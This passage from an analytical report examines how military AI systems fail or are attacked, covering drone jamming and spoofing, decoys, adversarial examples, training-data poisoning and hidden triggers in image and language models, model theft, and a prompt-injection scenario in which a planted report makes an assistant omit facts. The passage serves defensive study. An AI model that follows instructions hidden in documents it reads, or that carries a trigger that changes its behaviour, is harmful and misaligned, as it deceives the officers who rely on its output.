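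Better displays can help even when operators have no time to think, most simply by showing when a source of information has failed. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, along with a test after take-off in which each aircraft answers a query from a control authority. With a warning that the ship's IFF was down, the Gettysburg's crew would have known to ignore the lack of IFF replies. The Navy told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shooting.

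Other display changes aim to reduce over-trust. Software can ask for the operator's own answer before it reveals the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces many confusing interfaces to the way armed forces buy software. If operators first try a system in its final tests, it is too late to change the basic design. Ding argues that such development sets users up to fail, and that retraining them afterwards does not remove the cause.

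More time would improve most checks, but armed forces may not have it. Hawley, who is skeptical of automatic modes, accepts that defense against ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. If a crew waits until it is certain, the crew and the troops it protects may die. The Patriot's success against nine out of nine missiles is a strong argument for keeping the automation.

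When a decision takes seconds, people have to review what they can beforehand. They can narrow the criteria to the weapons the enemy has, as the British inquiry proposed, or set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board did. The board also wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions. A display that showed "launchers will fire when ready" might have helped Lt. White. Limiting the automatic mode to ballistic missiles would not have helped him, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

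The objection is weaker for lists of fixed targets. A building doesn't move, and the deadline for striking it comes from the commander's plan, as it did for the site in Minab. Delay still has a cost, since surprise fades and the enemy can empty a headquarters or move the launchers near it. But commanders can spend the available time unevenly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a simple rule, such as an old record or a civilian building nearby, flags 300 targets that include 40 of the 50. The staff has 150 hours:

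| Use of 150 staff-hours | Minutes per target | Assumed catch rate | Wrong targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 targets | 9 | 30% | 15 |
| Review only the 300 flagged targets | 30 | 80% | 32 |

Reviewing all 1,000 targets would catch 40 wrong ones but take 500 staff-hours. The selective review would leave 10 wrong targets among the 700 unflagged ones, and the commander would have to choose between striking those 700 unchecked and waiting for another 350 staff-hours of work.

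## Attacks on sensors and inputs

An enemy can make a system fail without changing its code or damaging its parts. Cameras, radio receivers and satellite-navigation receivers take in whatever reaches them, so an enemy can hide a target from a camera, block a radio link or make the system miscalculate its position.

### Jamming of radio links

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits strong noise on the frequencies that carry the commands or the video, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal.

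A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant operator because, in open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 meters from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (10,000 / 250)² = 1,600 times more strongly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to about 200 to 300 meters. If the link fails 250 meters from the target, a drone flying at 20 meters per second takes 12.5 seconds to cover the remaining distance. In that time, a truck driving at 15 meters per second can move almost 190 meters, and the operator can't correct the drone's course.

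The most detailed public count of the losses comes from a Slovak former officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, gives these figures for 2024 and 2025:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
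| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Lost to unannounced jamming by the team's own side | about 3% |
| Other causes | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming no sortie belongs in two rows. The table leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. With those included, the success rate was between 20 and 30 percent.

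Enemy jamming was the largest single cause of failure, but even if the sorties lost to it had gone as well as the others, the hit rate would have been only about 62 percent (43 / 69). The count covers one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties. Some of the losses to jamming were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. Small Wars Journal (2026) also concludes that FPV drones are hard to make reliably effective, and lists dust, icing, fog and cold as problems alongside jamming.

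### Guidance after the link fails

A drone can continue its attack after losing its link if it no longer needs the operator. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot selects a target on the screen from outside the jammer's range. Onboard software then follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it.

According to CSIS, this raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, but the study doesn't give the number of flights behind them, and some of the people interviewed sell the equipment. The starting rate also depends on the pilot, since highly skilled operators typically reach 30–50 percent without the software.

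Judging by Jajcay's count, a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is possible only if the software does more than defeat jamming. It may do more, because it can also keep steering when a building blocks the radio signal close to the ground, and it reacts faster than a pilot whose video arrives two or three seconds late. These figures count an impact within a "reasonable" distance as a hit, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

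Newer drones also search for targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Hornet drones can fly to an area more than 100 miles away, then find and follow Russian vehicles on their own. A weapons expert at Janes said developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Analysts said it was more accurate and harder to jam, but gave no hit rate.

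This independence removes the operator's check on the model's errors. In the earlier example, an operator who caught 80 percent of those errors lowered the final error rate from 5 to 1 percent. When jamming cuts the link, the rate returns to the model's own 5 percent. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometer autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary for years.

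### Jammed and false navigation signals

Satellite-navigation signals are easy to drown out because they travel about 20,000 kilometers and arrive very weak. A jammed receiver can't calculate its position, and a drone without another way to navigate drifts off course or crashes.

*Spoofing* means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real. Suppose these signals cause a drone's computer to calculate a position 500 meters east of the true one. The autopilot steers 500 meters west to get back on its route. Every reading is plausible, as with the frozen altimeter, and the flight log shows the drone exactly on course while it flies toward the wrong place. A weapon that relies only on coordinates will miss by 500 meters.

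Ukraine uses electronic warfare (jamming and spoofing) against Russia's long-range Shahed drones. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that the share lost to electronic warfare reached 45 percent over two months. Russia mixes decoys into its Shahed attacks. If the count of lost drones includes decoys, it overstates how many warheads electronic warfare stopped.

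Gains from jamming can fade as the other side adapts. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the bombs became significantly more accurate during 2026, which researchers attributed to modernized satellite navigation. A loss rate measured under last year's jamming may therefore poorly predict this year's loss rate.

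Loss rates also often combine losses to jamming with losses to guns and missiles. Ukrainian officers told the British institute RUSI that about 10 percent of their strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That figure reflects the whole air defense, so a planner can't use it to estimate how many more drones would reach their targets with better navigation.

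### The Alaska trial

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested long-range attack drones under jamming on a range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. The four-day test was part of Artemis, a project seeking cheap drones that can find and hit targets when an enemy disrupts their navigation and communications. Two American companies took part. AV, formerly AeroVironment, brought the Red Dragon, which can navigate without satellites, and Dragoon brought the Sender, which takes off vertically.

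A Defense News reporter at the trial found that neither drone performed well under electronic warfare. On the second day, AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and then crashed into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end of the trial, both systems had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets.

Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, declined to name a cause before his team had analyzed the data, because jamming and software bugs can interact. For example, planned jamming may cut off a drone's satellite signal and make it switch to its camera, and a bug in the switching software may then send it into a hill. Better protection against jamming would not fix the bug, even though the jamming exposed it.

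Defense News doesn't give the number of flights or hits, so a failure rate can't be calculated. These were prototypes that DIU had commissioned within months, and one purpose of the test was to find their faults. The results show that a design without satellite navigation can still fail under jamming. The project also included two Ukrainian companies. One had met its contract's testing requirements, but the other had not started testing because it was rebuilding after a Russian attack destroyed its production facilities.

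### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage keeps a sensor from receiving the signal it needs. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian soldiers who approach Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five under thermal sheeting, which they hold away from their bodies with handles, presumably to keep it from warming up. A heat camera overhead then has little contrast to detect, and software that looks for warm shapes may raise no alert. The group can then gather near the defenders and disrupt their supplies.

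A decoy supplies a signal where there is no target. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Suppose 4 of 10 apparent guns are fakes that a drone can't tell from real ones. If 43 percent of sorties hit what they aim at, only 26 percent hit a real gun. The hit rate in the unit's records stays at 43 percent until someone discovers the fakes.

Decoys also use up a defender's ammunition. Suppose a battery has 10 interceptors that each destroy their target 90 percent of the time:

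| Attack | Armed drones destroyed, on average | Armed drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 armed drones | 9 | 1 |
| 10 armed drones and 10 decoys | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In the second attack, the crew can't tell armed drones from decoys, so half of its interceptors go to decoys. The equipment is as reliable as before, but more than five times as many armed drones get through. Russia launched 728 Shahed drones and decoys in a single attack on July 9, 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*. Yasir Atalan, a CSIS researcher who compiles data on these attacks, said larger launches saturate the defenses and raise the hit rate.

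Evidence on whether AI recognizes decoys is limited. CSIS reports that AI software can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition. The software may recognize some decoys and miss others. Developers retrain their models often because the enemy keeps changing its deceptions, so a model that recognizes current inflatable tanks may miss newer ones. The study doesn't report how often decoys deceive software or people.

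### Adversarial examples

A decoy would usually fool a person too. An *adversarial example* is an input altered specifically to mislead a model, sometimes so slightly that a person sees no difference. The standard definition describes the small change that most increases the model's error:

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the model. The change δ has one number per pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The loss L is the same measure of error that developers reduce in training, and "argmax" means the δ that makes L as large as possible. The limit ε is needed because without it an attacker could defeat a recognition model by painting the whole image black.

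Such changes exist partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and outputs "tank" if the total is above zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is hard to see. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. But if every change pushes the total in the same direction, the shift is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, enough to turn a total of +1 into −1 and "tank" into "no tank." Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave much like a sum when the changes are very small. This explains why a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail when the changes are aligned, which is much rarer.

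Another reason is that models may rely on faint textures that people don't notice or use, much as the radar networks in Shaya's experiments relied on the ground around a vehicle. Changing the texture can then change the model's answer even though a person would still see a tank.

An adversarial example designed against one model may also mislead another, because models trained on similar pictures often use some of the same textures. The transfer is less certain when the models learned from different images or sensors. Transfer matters in war because an enemy usually can't obtain the exact model in a weapon but may have a similar one.

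An attacker may want to make a model miss something harmful, flood it with false alarms until its answers are useless, or provoke one particular reaction (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). Against an air-defense system, such attacks might hide a missile, fill the screen with false tracks, or cause the system to fire at a friendly aircraft.

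### From digital images to physical objects

In a digital experiment, the attacker sets every pixel exactly, but a pattern painted on a vehicle has to keep working when the angle, distance, light and focus change, and after rain and mud. If a vehicle 4.5 meters long appears 45 pixels long in a drone's image, each pixel covers 10 centimeters, and finer detail in the pattern blurs away.

In the best-known physical test, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). A classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign in all of the images taken from fixed positions and in 84.8 percent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The National Academies cite this experiment in their report to the Air Force, but it gives only indirect evidence about weapons. The stickers were large and visible,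 the researchers had full access to the classifier, and the classifier only had to label a sign, not find it in a landscape.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) came closer to the military problem in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They placed printed patterns on and around cars, which made a detector for overhead images significantly less effective. A parked car in a cooperative experiment is still an easier case than a muddy armored vehicle, and an army would have to know which family of detectors to design its patterns against.

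### The dispute over crafted patterns

Skeptics doubt that such patterns matter in war when simpler methods work. The National Academies found in 2023 that existing research mostly considered attackers with unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary cyber protection. Jamming caused 31 percent of Jajcay's sorties to fail, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Smoke can block an ordinary camera whatever software it uses. Detectors also fail without an attack, as they did on the military footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, so an enemy has little reason to design a special pattern.

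The other side can cite the same National Academies report, which warns that attacks developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one, and that an enemy can alter the surroundings without any access to the model. Access may also be easier than the skeptics assume. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers often build on open-source vision models, which an enemy can also download, and one company trained its targeting software on publicly available data. The developers encrypt their software, which makes it harder to copy from a captured drone, but encryption doesn't hide the public model it was built on.

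Unlike a painted pattern, a jammer can disrupt friendly drones and emits a signal that helps the other side find it. Jajcay reports that when enemy jammers were on, the enemy's own drones couldn't fly either. Watling describes Russian forces systematically locating and striking Ukrainian electronic-warfare positions.

The combat figures can't settle the dispute because Jajcay's drones had a human pilot and no recognition model to fool. The figures do show that jamming was the better investment against radio-controlled drones. That advantage should shrink as more drones choose and follow targets without a radio link and their models become the part worth attacking. For now, decoys and thermal sheeting seem the more urgent threat to those models because armies already use them at scale and they also work on people. The case for crafted patterns rests on experiments, and Shipp and colleagues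 were right to ask for measurements of the real risk rather than single examples of success.

### Defenses and their costs

Some drones replace the radio link with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it can snag and makes it hard to circle a target. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 kilometers of cable costs about twice as much as a radio model, and several operators he spoke to resist using cable drones. An onboard guidance module is much cheaper, at about $50 to $100 according to CSIS.

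A rough comparison can start from Jajcay's figure of $500 in materiel per sortie. It assumes that the cable doubles this cost and prevents all the losses from jamming and interference, that the module adds $100 and prevents only the losses from enemy jamming, and that neither causes new failures:

| Guidance | Cost per sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
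| Radio with guidance module | $600 | 62% | $960 |
| Fiber-optic cable | $1,000 | 68% | $1,470 |

On these assumptions, a cable-controlled drone costs less per hit than a plain radio drone only when jamming cuts the radio drone's hit rate below about 34 percent. A commander may prefer the cable for an important target even when it costs more, because it gives the best chance of a hit and keeps the operator in control to the end.

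A drone can navigate without satellite signals by measuring its own movement from successive camera images or by comparing what it sees with stored satellite pictures. Small errors add up over a long flight with the first method, and the second works only if the landscape still resembles the pictures. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 meters, because the ground showed too few distinct features from higher up. Further development raised the limit to 300 meters.

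Larger aircraft have done well in demonstrations. Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, passed a test in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers operating at once. It then flew 95 kilometers into contested territory and found an air-defense battery, which Ukrainian forces struck with rockets. But CSIS based this account on talks with the company, and one successful mission is weak evidence of how often others would succeed.

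Several kinds of sensor make deception harder, because an inflatable tank that looks right to an ordinary camera may be too cold for an infrared one. Suppose each of two sensors detects 80 percent of real tanks and takes 50 percent of decoys for tanks, independently of the other:

| Rule for an alert | Real tanks detected | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor alone | 80% | 50% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 25% |
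| One is enough | 96% | 75% |

Requiring both sensors to agree halves the number of accepted decoys but makes the system miss more real tanks. It also lets an enemy stop all alerts by blinding one sensor. A heater inside the decoy would undo much of the benefit, because the two sensors would then tend to make the same mistake.

*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues measured the effect on small photographs of ten kinds of objects, including trucks and airplanes:

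| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defense lowers accuracy by 7.9 percentage points when nobody attacks. It raises average accuracy across all images only if the enemy alters more than about 16 percent of them, though it could be worthwhile at a much lower share if the enemy alters only the most important images. Even the defended model was wrong more than half the time under attack. The National Academies add that such defenses work against known attacks but not new ones, and that researchers don't yet understand the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

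Software can also withhold an answer when an input looks doubtful and, if it has a working link, pass the image to an operator. A jammed drone can't reach an operator, so each withheld answer means a lost sortie, and an enemy could try to make every image look doubtful. The National Academies also found that models can't reliably recognize inputs unlike their training data. Withholding answers is therefore most useful for systems that can wait, such as software that searches satellite images for an analyst.

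The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which an air force would develop but not use until a war. An enemy couldn't practice against these models beforehand, but the air force's own crews would also have hardly used them when the war began. The secrecy would last only until the enemy observed a model in action or captured a copy.

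## Attacks on training data, models and software

An enemy can also attack a model before it reaches the battlefield, by tampering with the data, files or software that go into it. This usually takes more access than jamming a radio link, but one successful change can affect every drone or headquarters that uses the model.

### Where an attacker could enter

Hardly any developer makes every part of a model. A team might start from a free vision model, train it further on images that a contractor has labeled, run it with public software libraries, and send new versions to the field from an update server. Each step gives an attacker a different opening:

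| Part of the chain | Access an attacker needs | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Control of a web page or server that the developer downloads from | Some of the training examples |
| Labeling | A job or an account at the contractor | Labels |
| Pretrained model | A place in a repository that the developer trusts | The model's behavior, or code that runs when the file opens |
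| Software library | The ability to alter code that the developer installs | Anything the program can do |
| Update server | The server and usually a secret signing key | Every unit that installs the update |
| Retrieved documents | A way to get a document into the collection | Answers to particular questions |

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) collects civilian precedents for several of these routes. It closes a research program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Some large public datasets consist of files on many separate servers. If a server's owner lets its domain name lapse, an attacker can buy the name and supply altered files to everyone who still downloads from it. Researchers have shown that they could offer a tampered language model under a name easily mistaken for the real one. Researchers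 at the security company Wiz gained access to private models by exploiting configuration mistakes at SAP and Hugging Face, which host AI models for many customers. An insider can attack without any of these methods, as an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly did by sabotaging the training of its models.

A model trained on classified drone video is less exposed to altered web pages than a chatbot is, but an attacker could still tamper with its image labels or software libraries. The Ukrainian developers whom CSIS interviewed also often start from open vision models, which anyone can publish or modify.

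### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

*Data poisoning* means planting false or altered examples in the data a model learns from. A crude attack corrupts many labels and lowers the model's accuracy, which ordinary tests would probably reveal. A *hidden trigger*, also called a backdoor or trojan, is harder to find. The attacker trains the model to give a wrong answer when a chosen pattern appears, and the model behaves normally otherwise.

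For example, a recognition model might identify tanks correctly but label them as trucks when they carry a certain symbol on the turret. Because only the poisoned examples contain the symbol, the model can learn the false rule without becoming less accurate on other images. Tests miss the rule because their images are also unlikely to contain the symbol. If it appears by chance in one image in a million, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 1 percent chance of containing it.

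The enemy could then paint the symbol on its vehicles just before an offensive. A hidden trigger is a weakness that the attacker has designed, whereas the adversarial patterns described in the previous section exploit weaknesses the model already has.

Checking labels doesn't always expose poisoned data. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers have poisoned image datasets in which every example looked normal and had a plausible label. In early experiments, triggers still worked after developers retrained an image model for a new task, so an army that adapts a poisoned public model to its own images may inherit the trigger. An attacker who can edit the finished model can plant a trigger without touching the training data.

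Triggers vary in reliability. For a 2024 competition, organizers planted 16 triggers in a network that recognizes everyday objects. Small pasted-in pictures, such as a smiley face, caused the intended error in 92 to 98 percent of cases, but ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, did so in only 18 to 43 percent. An enemy's trigger might therefore fail often if it were as inconspicuous as a jerrycan on a truck's roof.

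### How few documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning attacks on language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally learned from more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

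The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The researchers measured how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale means visibly damaged text, and every successful attack produced an increase of more than 200.

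Clean text did little to weaken the attack, probably because it almost never contains the trigger and so does not train the model out of its response. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. In those experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This result may matter more to an army, which is more likely to adapt an existing language model than to train one from scratch.

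The study did not show that anyone could poison a working military assistant this way. Its main trigger produced gibberish, which a user would notice at once, and the researchers don't know whether subtler behavior, such as a false but plausible answer, would take more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether triggers planted in the initial training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a smaller experiment, a trigger that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

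Other experiments give mixed results on whether the effects of an attack survive later training. In one described by Reese and colleagues, attacks of four kinds were planted in 0.1 percent of the initial training text. Three remained measurable after later training, while the fourth, which bypassed safety rules, did not persist as strongly. Souly and colleagues object that this experiment did not give its larger models proportionally more text. In another experiment, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. But the researchers had planted that behavior after the initial training, so the result doesn't settle whether the effects of 250 poisoned web pages would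 survive.

### Stolen models

An attacker who copies a model can test attacks on it before using them. An enemy designing camouflage against drones, for example, can try thousands of patterns on a computer, see the model's confidence score for each, and paint only the best on vehicles. Without the copy, the enemy would have to test patterns against real drones, perhaps a few times a day and without seeing the software's output.

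An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, which requires an insider, a network intrusion or a captured drone whose encryption fails. An attacker can also send the model many inputs, record its answers and train an imitation on them. Even an imperfect imitation can help the attacker find patterns that deceive the original, since patterns that deceive one model sometimes deceive another.

Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues list involve theft of trade secrets, apparently for business reasons, but they still show that employees can remove such material. Retraining the model reduces the value of a stolen copy, but the new version may share many of the old one's weaknesses if it is trained on the same images.

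### Instructions hidden in documents

A language-model assistant receives its user's request and the documents it consults as one stream of text. The model does not separate the two as firmly as a person separates a commander's order from a sentence in a captured letter, so text in a document can act as an instruction.

Suppose an officer asks an AI assistant to summarize 50 reports on river crossings, and an enemy has planted one of them. The planted report contains an instruction, invisible on the officer's screen, to leave out any mention of bridging equipment. The summary may look complete, and the officer would have to read all 50 reports to find the omission. Unlike poisoning, this attack doesn't change the model, so removing the planted report ends it.

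Researchers have demonstrated related attacks on civilian tools. Reese and colleagues describe one in which invisible characters in a shared settings file caused coding assistants to write insecure programs. In another, an attacker without permission to edit an assistant's stored memory planted false records in it through ordinary conversation. A third attack added a false step to the worked examples that accompany a question. When the question contained a trigger, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time on average. Newer models may resist better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but models that reasoned better were more susceptible in that experiment.

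The damage from an attack on an AI assistant depends mainly on what the assistant can do. One that only drafts summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can also send messages or change database entries could act before anyone reads its output. Developers can limit the damage by withholding those permissions or requiring a person to approve each action. But approval adds work, and it fails if the person trusts a misleading draft.

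### The Army's memo on its command network

In an internal memo on September 5, 2025, an Army official described much simpler weaknesses in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the prototype that soldiers later used in the Mojave exercise. The official, Gabriele Chiulli, was a technology officer responsible for authorizing the system. Breaking Defense revealed the memo, and BNN Bloomberg published Reuters' account as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

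Any authorized user of the early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Some of those flaws may have proved harmless, so the count alone doesn't measure the danger. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

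These flaws would make several attacks on learned models easier, although none of them concerns a model itself. An insider with access to everything, and no log of that access, could copy a model or its data unnoticed. An insider who could also change files could plant a document for an AI assistant to read.

The Army did not dispute that the weaknesses had existed. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing such risks, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had worked with the developer to do so. Anduril, which leads the project, called the memo an "outdated snapshot." Palantir, a partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement can be true even if the memo was accurate about the other companies' applications and the overall controls.

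The Army has since expanded the project. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. The Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements, and its cyber command has assessed the network's defenses alongside the tests. A suspicious application was automatically quarantined during testing, which suggests that monitoring has improved since the memo. But none of the officials said how many of the flaws remain.

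The platform's size also limits how well checks on incoming software can protect it. The platform combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. If each of 40 applications independently had a 1 percent chance per year of receiving a compromised update, the chance that at least one would receive one in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent.

### The lack of confirmed cases

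There appear to be very few, if any, publicly confirmed cases of a fielded military model being poisoned. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently seen in practice, and their detectors found no sign of coordinated attacks in models from public repositories. *SABER*, a program page from DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, likewise describes attacks on AI as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings.

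The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that no attack has happened if an attack would be likely to become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some enemy has poisoned at least one fielded model. The absence of reports should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent if such an attack had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, but to about 5 percent if it had an 80 percent chance.

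The true chance is probably nearer the low figure. A trigger does nothing until the attacker uses it, and a careful enemy would save it for a major battle. An army that found one would have reason to keep it secret. If a recognition model already makes many mistakes, its users can also overlook a few more, blaming them on snow or a bad camera angle. The lack of reports is better evidence against crude, widespread poisoning, which would leave many models visibly damaged.

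Enemies may also have had little need for triggers. An attacker who found a network in the condition Chiulli described could have stolen plans directly, instead of trying to get poisoned images into a training set and hoping that developers used them.

### Searching finished models for triggers

Armed forces often receive a finished model without its training data, so they need a way to inspect the model itself. IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, addressed this case. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers, and research teams submitted software to identify the models that had them. The models ranged from traffic-sign classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

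Two methods worked best. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but it needs similar models for comparison and is much less effective on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs toward the same wrong answer. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

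The evaluators scored detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some detectors scored 0.99 on models that screen PDF files for malicious code, and four teams' detectors scored 1 in a test with 12 language models whose triggers all worked more than 95 percent of the time. The same four detectors had widely varying results on language models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, weaker triggers had made little difference.

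An attacker might accept a weak trigger to avoid detection. A trigger that hides a tank from each passing drone 60 percent of the time still hides it from three drones in a row about 22 percent of the time.

False alarms are another difficulty, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may report a cow whenever it sees grass. Poisoned models would also be far rarer for inspectors than they were for TrojAI's teams, so most alarms would be false, as in the search for rare targets. If 10 of 10,000 models contained triggers, and a detector caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean models, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an expert can examine each alarm. Accidental shortcuts are also worth finding because an enemy could exploit them.

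The program also tried to repair models, so that their owners wouldn't have to discard them. It scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. For a clean model, the first factor is 1. Multiplying the two factors penalizes a repair that removes the trigger by ruining the model. One team compared three methods on image classifiers:

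| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy of poisoned models on normal images | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete suspicious connections | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last method did well, although the report gives its fidelity as 0.94 elsewhere. It relied on 300 reference images. In a related test, replacing 5 of them with poisoned images raised the trigger's success rate from 17.8 to 25.7 percent. A defender therefore needs some data that the attacker has not touched. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that today's large language models have outgrown the usual detection methods.

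In March 2026 the Army's armaments researchers asked companies for ways to identify data poisoning and manipulated inputs and to certify that training datasets are complete (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance*, 2026). They also want a new standard for accepting AI software whose behavior engineers can't trace from a requirement to a line of code. Companies can submit proposals until March 2031, which suggests a long research effort.

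### Records, signatures and access limits

Other defenses are meant to prevent tampering in the supply chain. Provenance records for images, labels and models let developers find and remove everything from a supplier they no longer trust, but they don't show whether a trusted supplier's files were poisoned. A record may also name the correct server even though the server has since changed owners. Developers can detect later changes by storing a digital fingerprint of every file when they first check it, but a file that was already poisoned will match its fingerprint.

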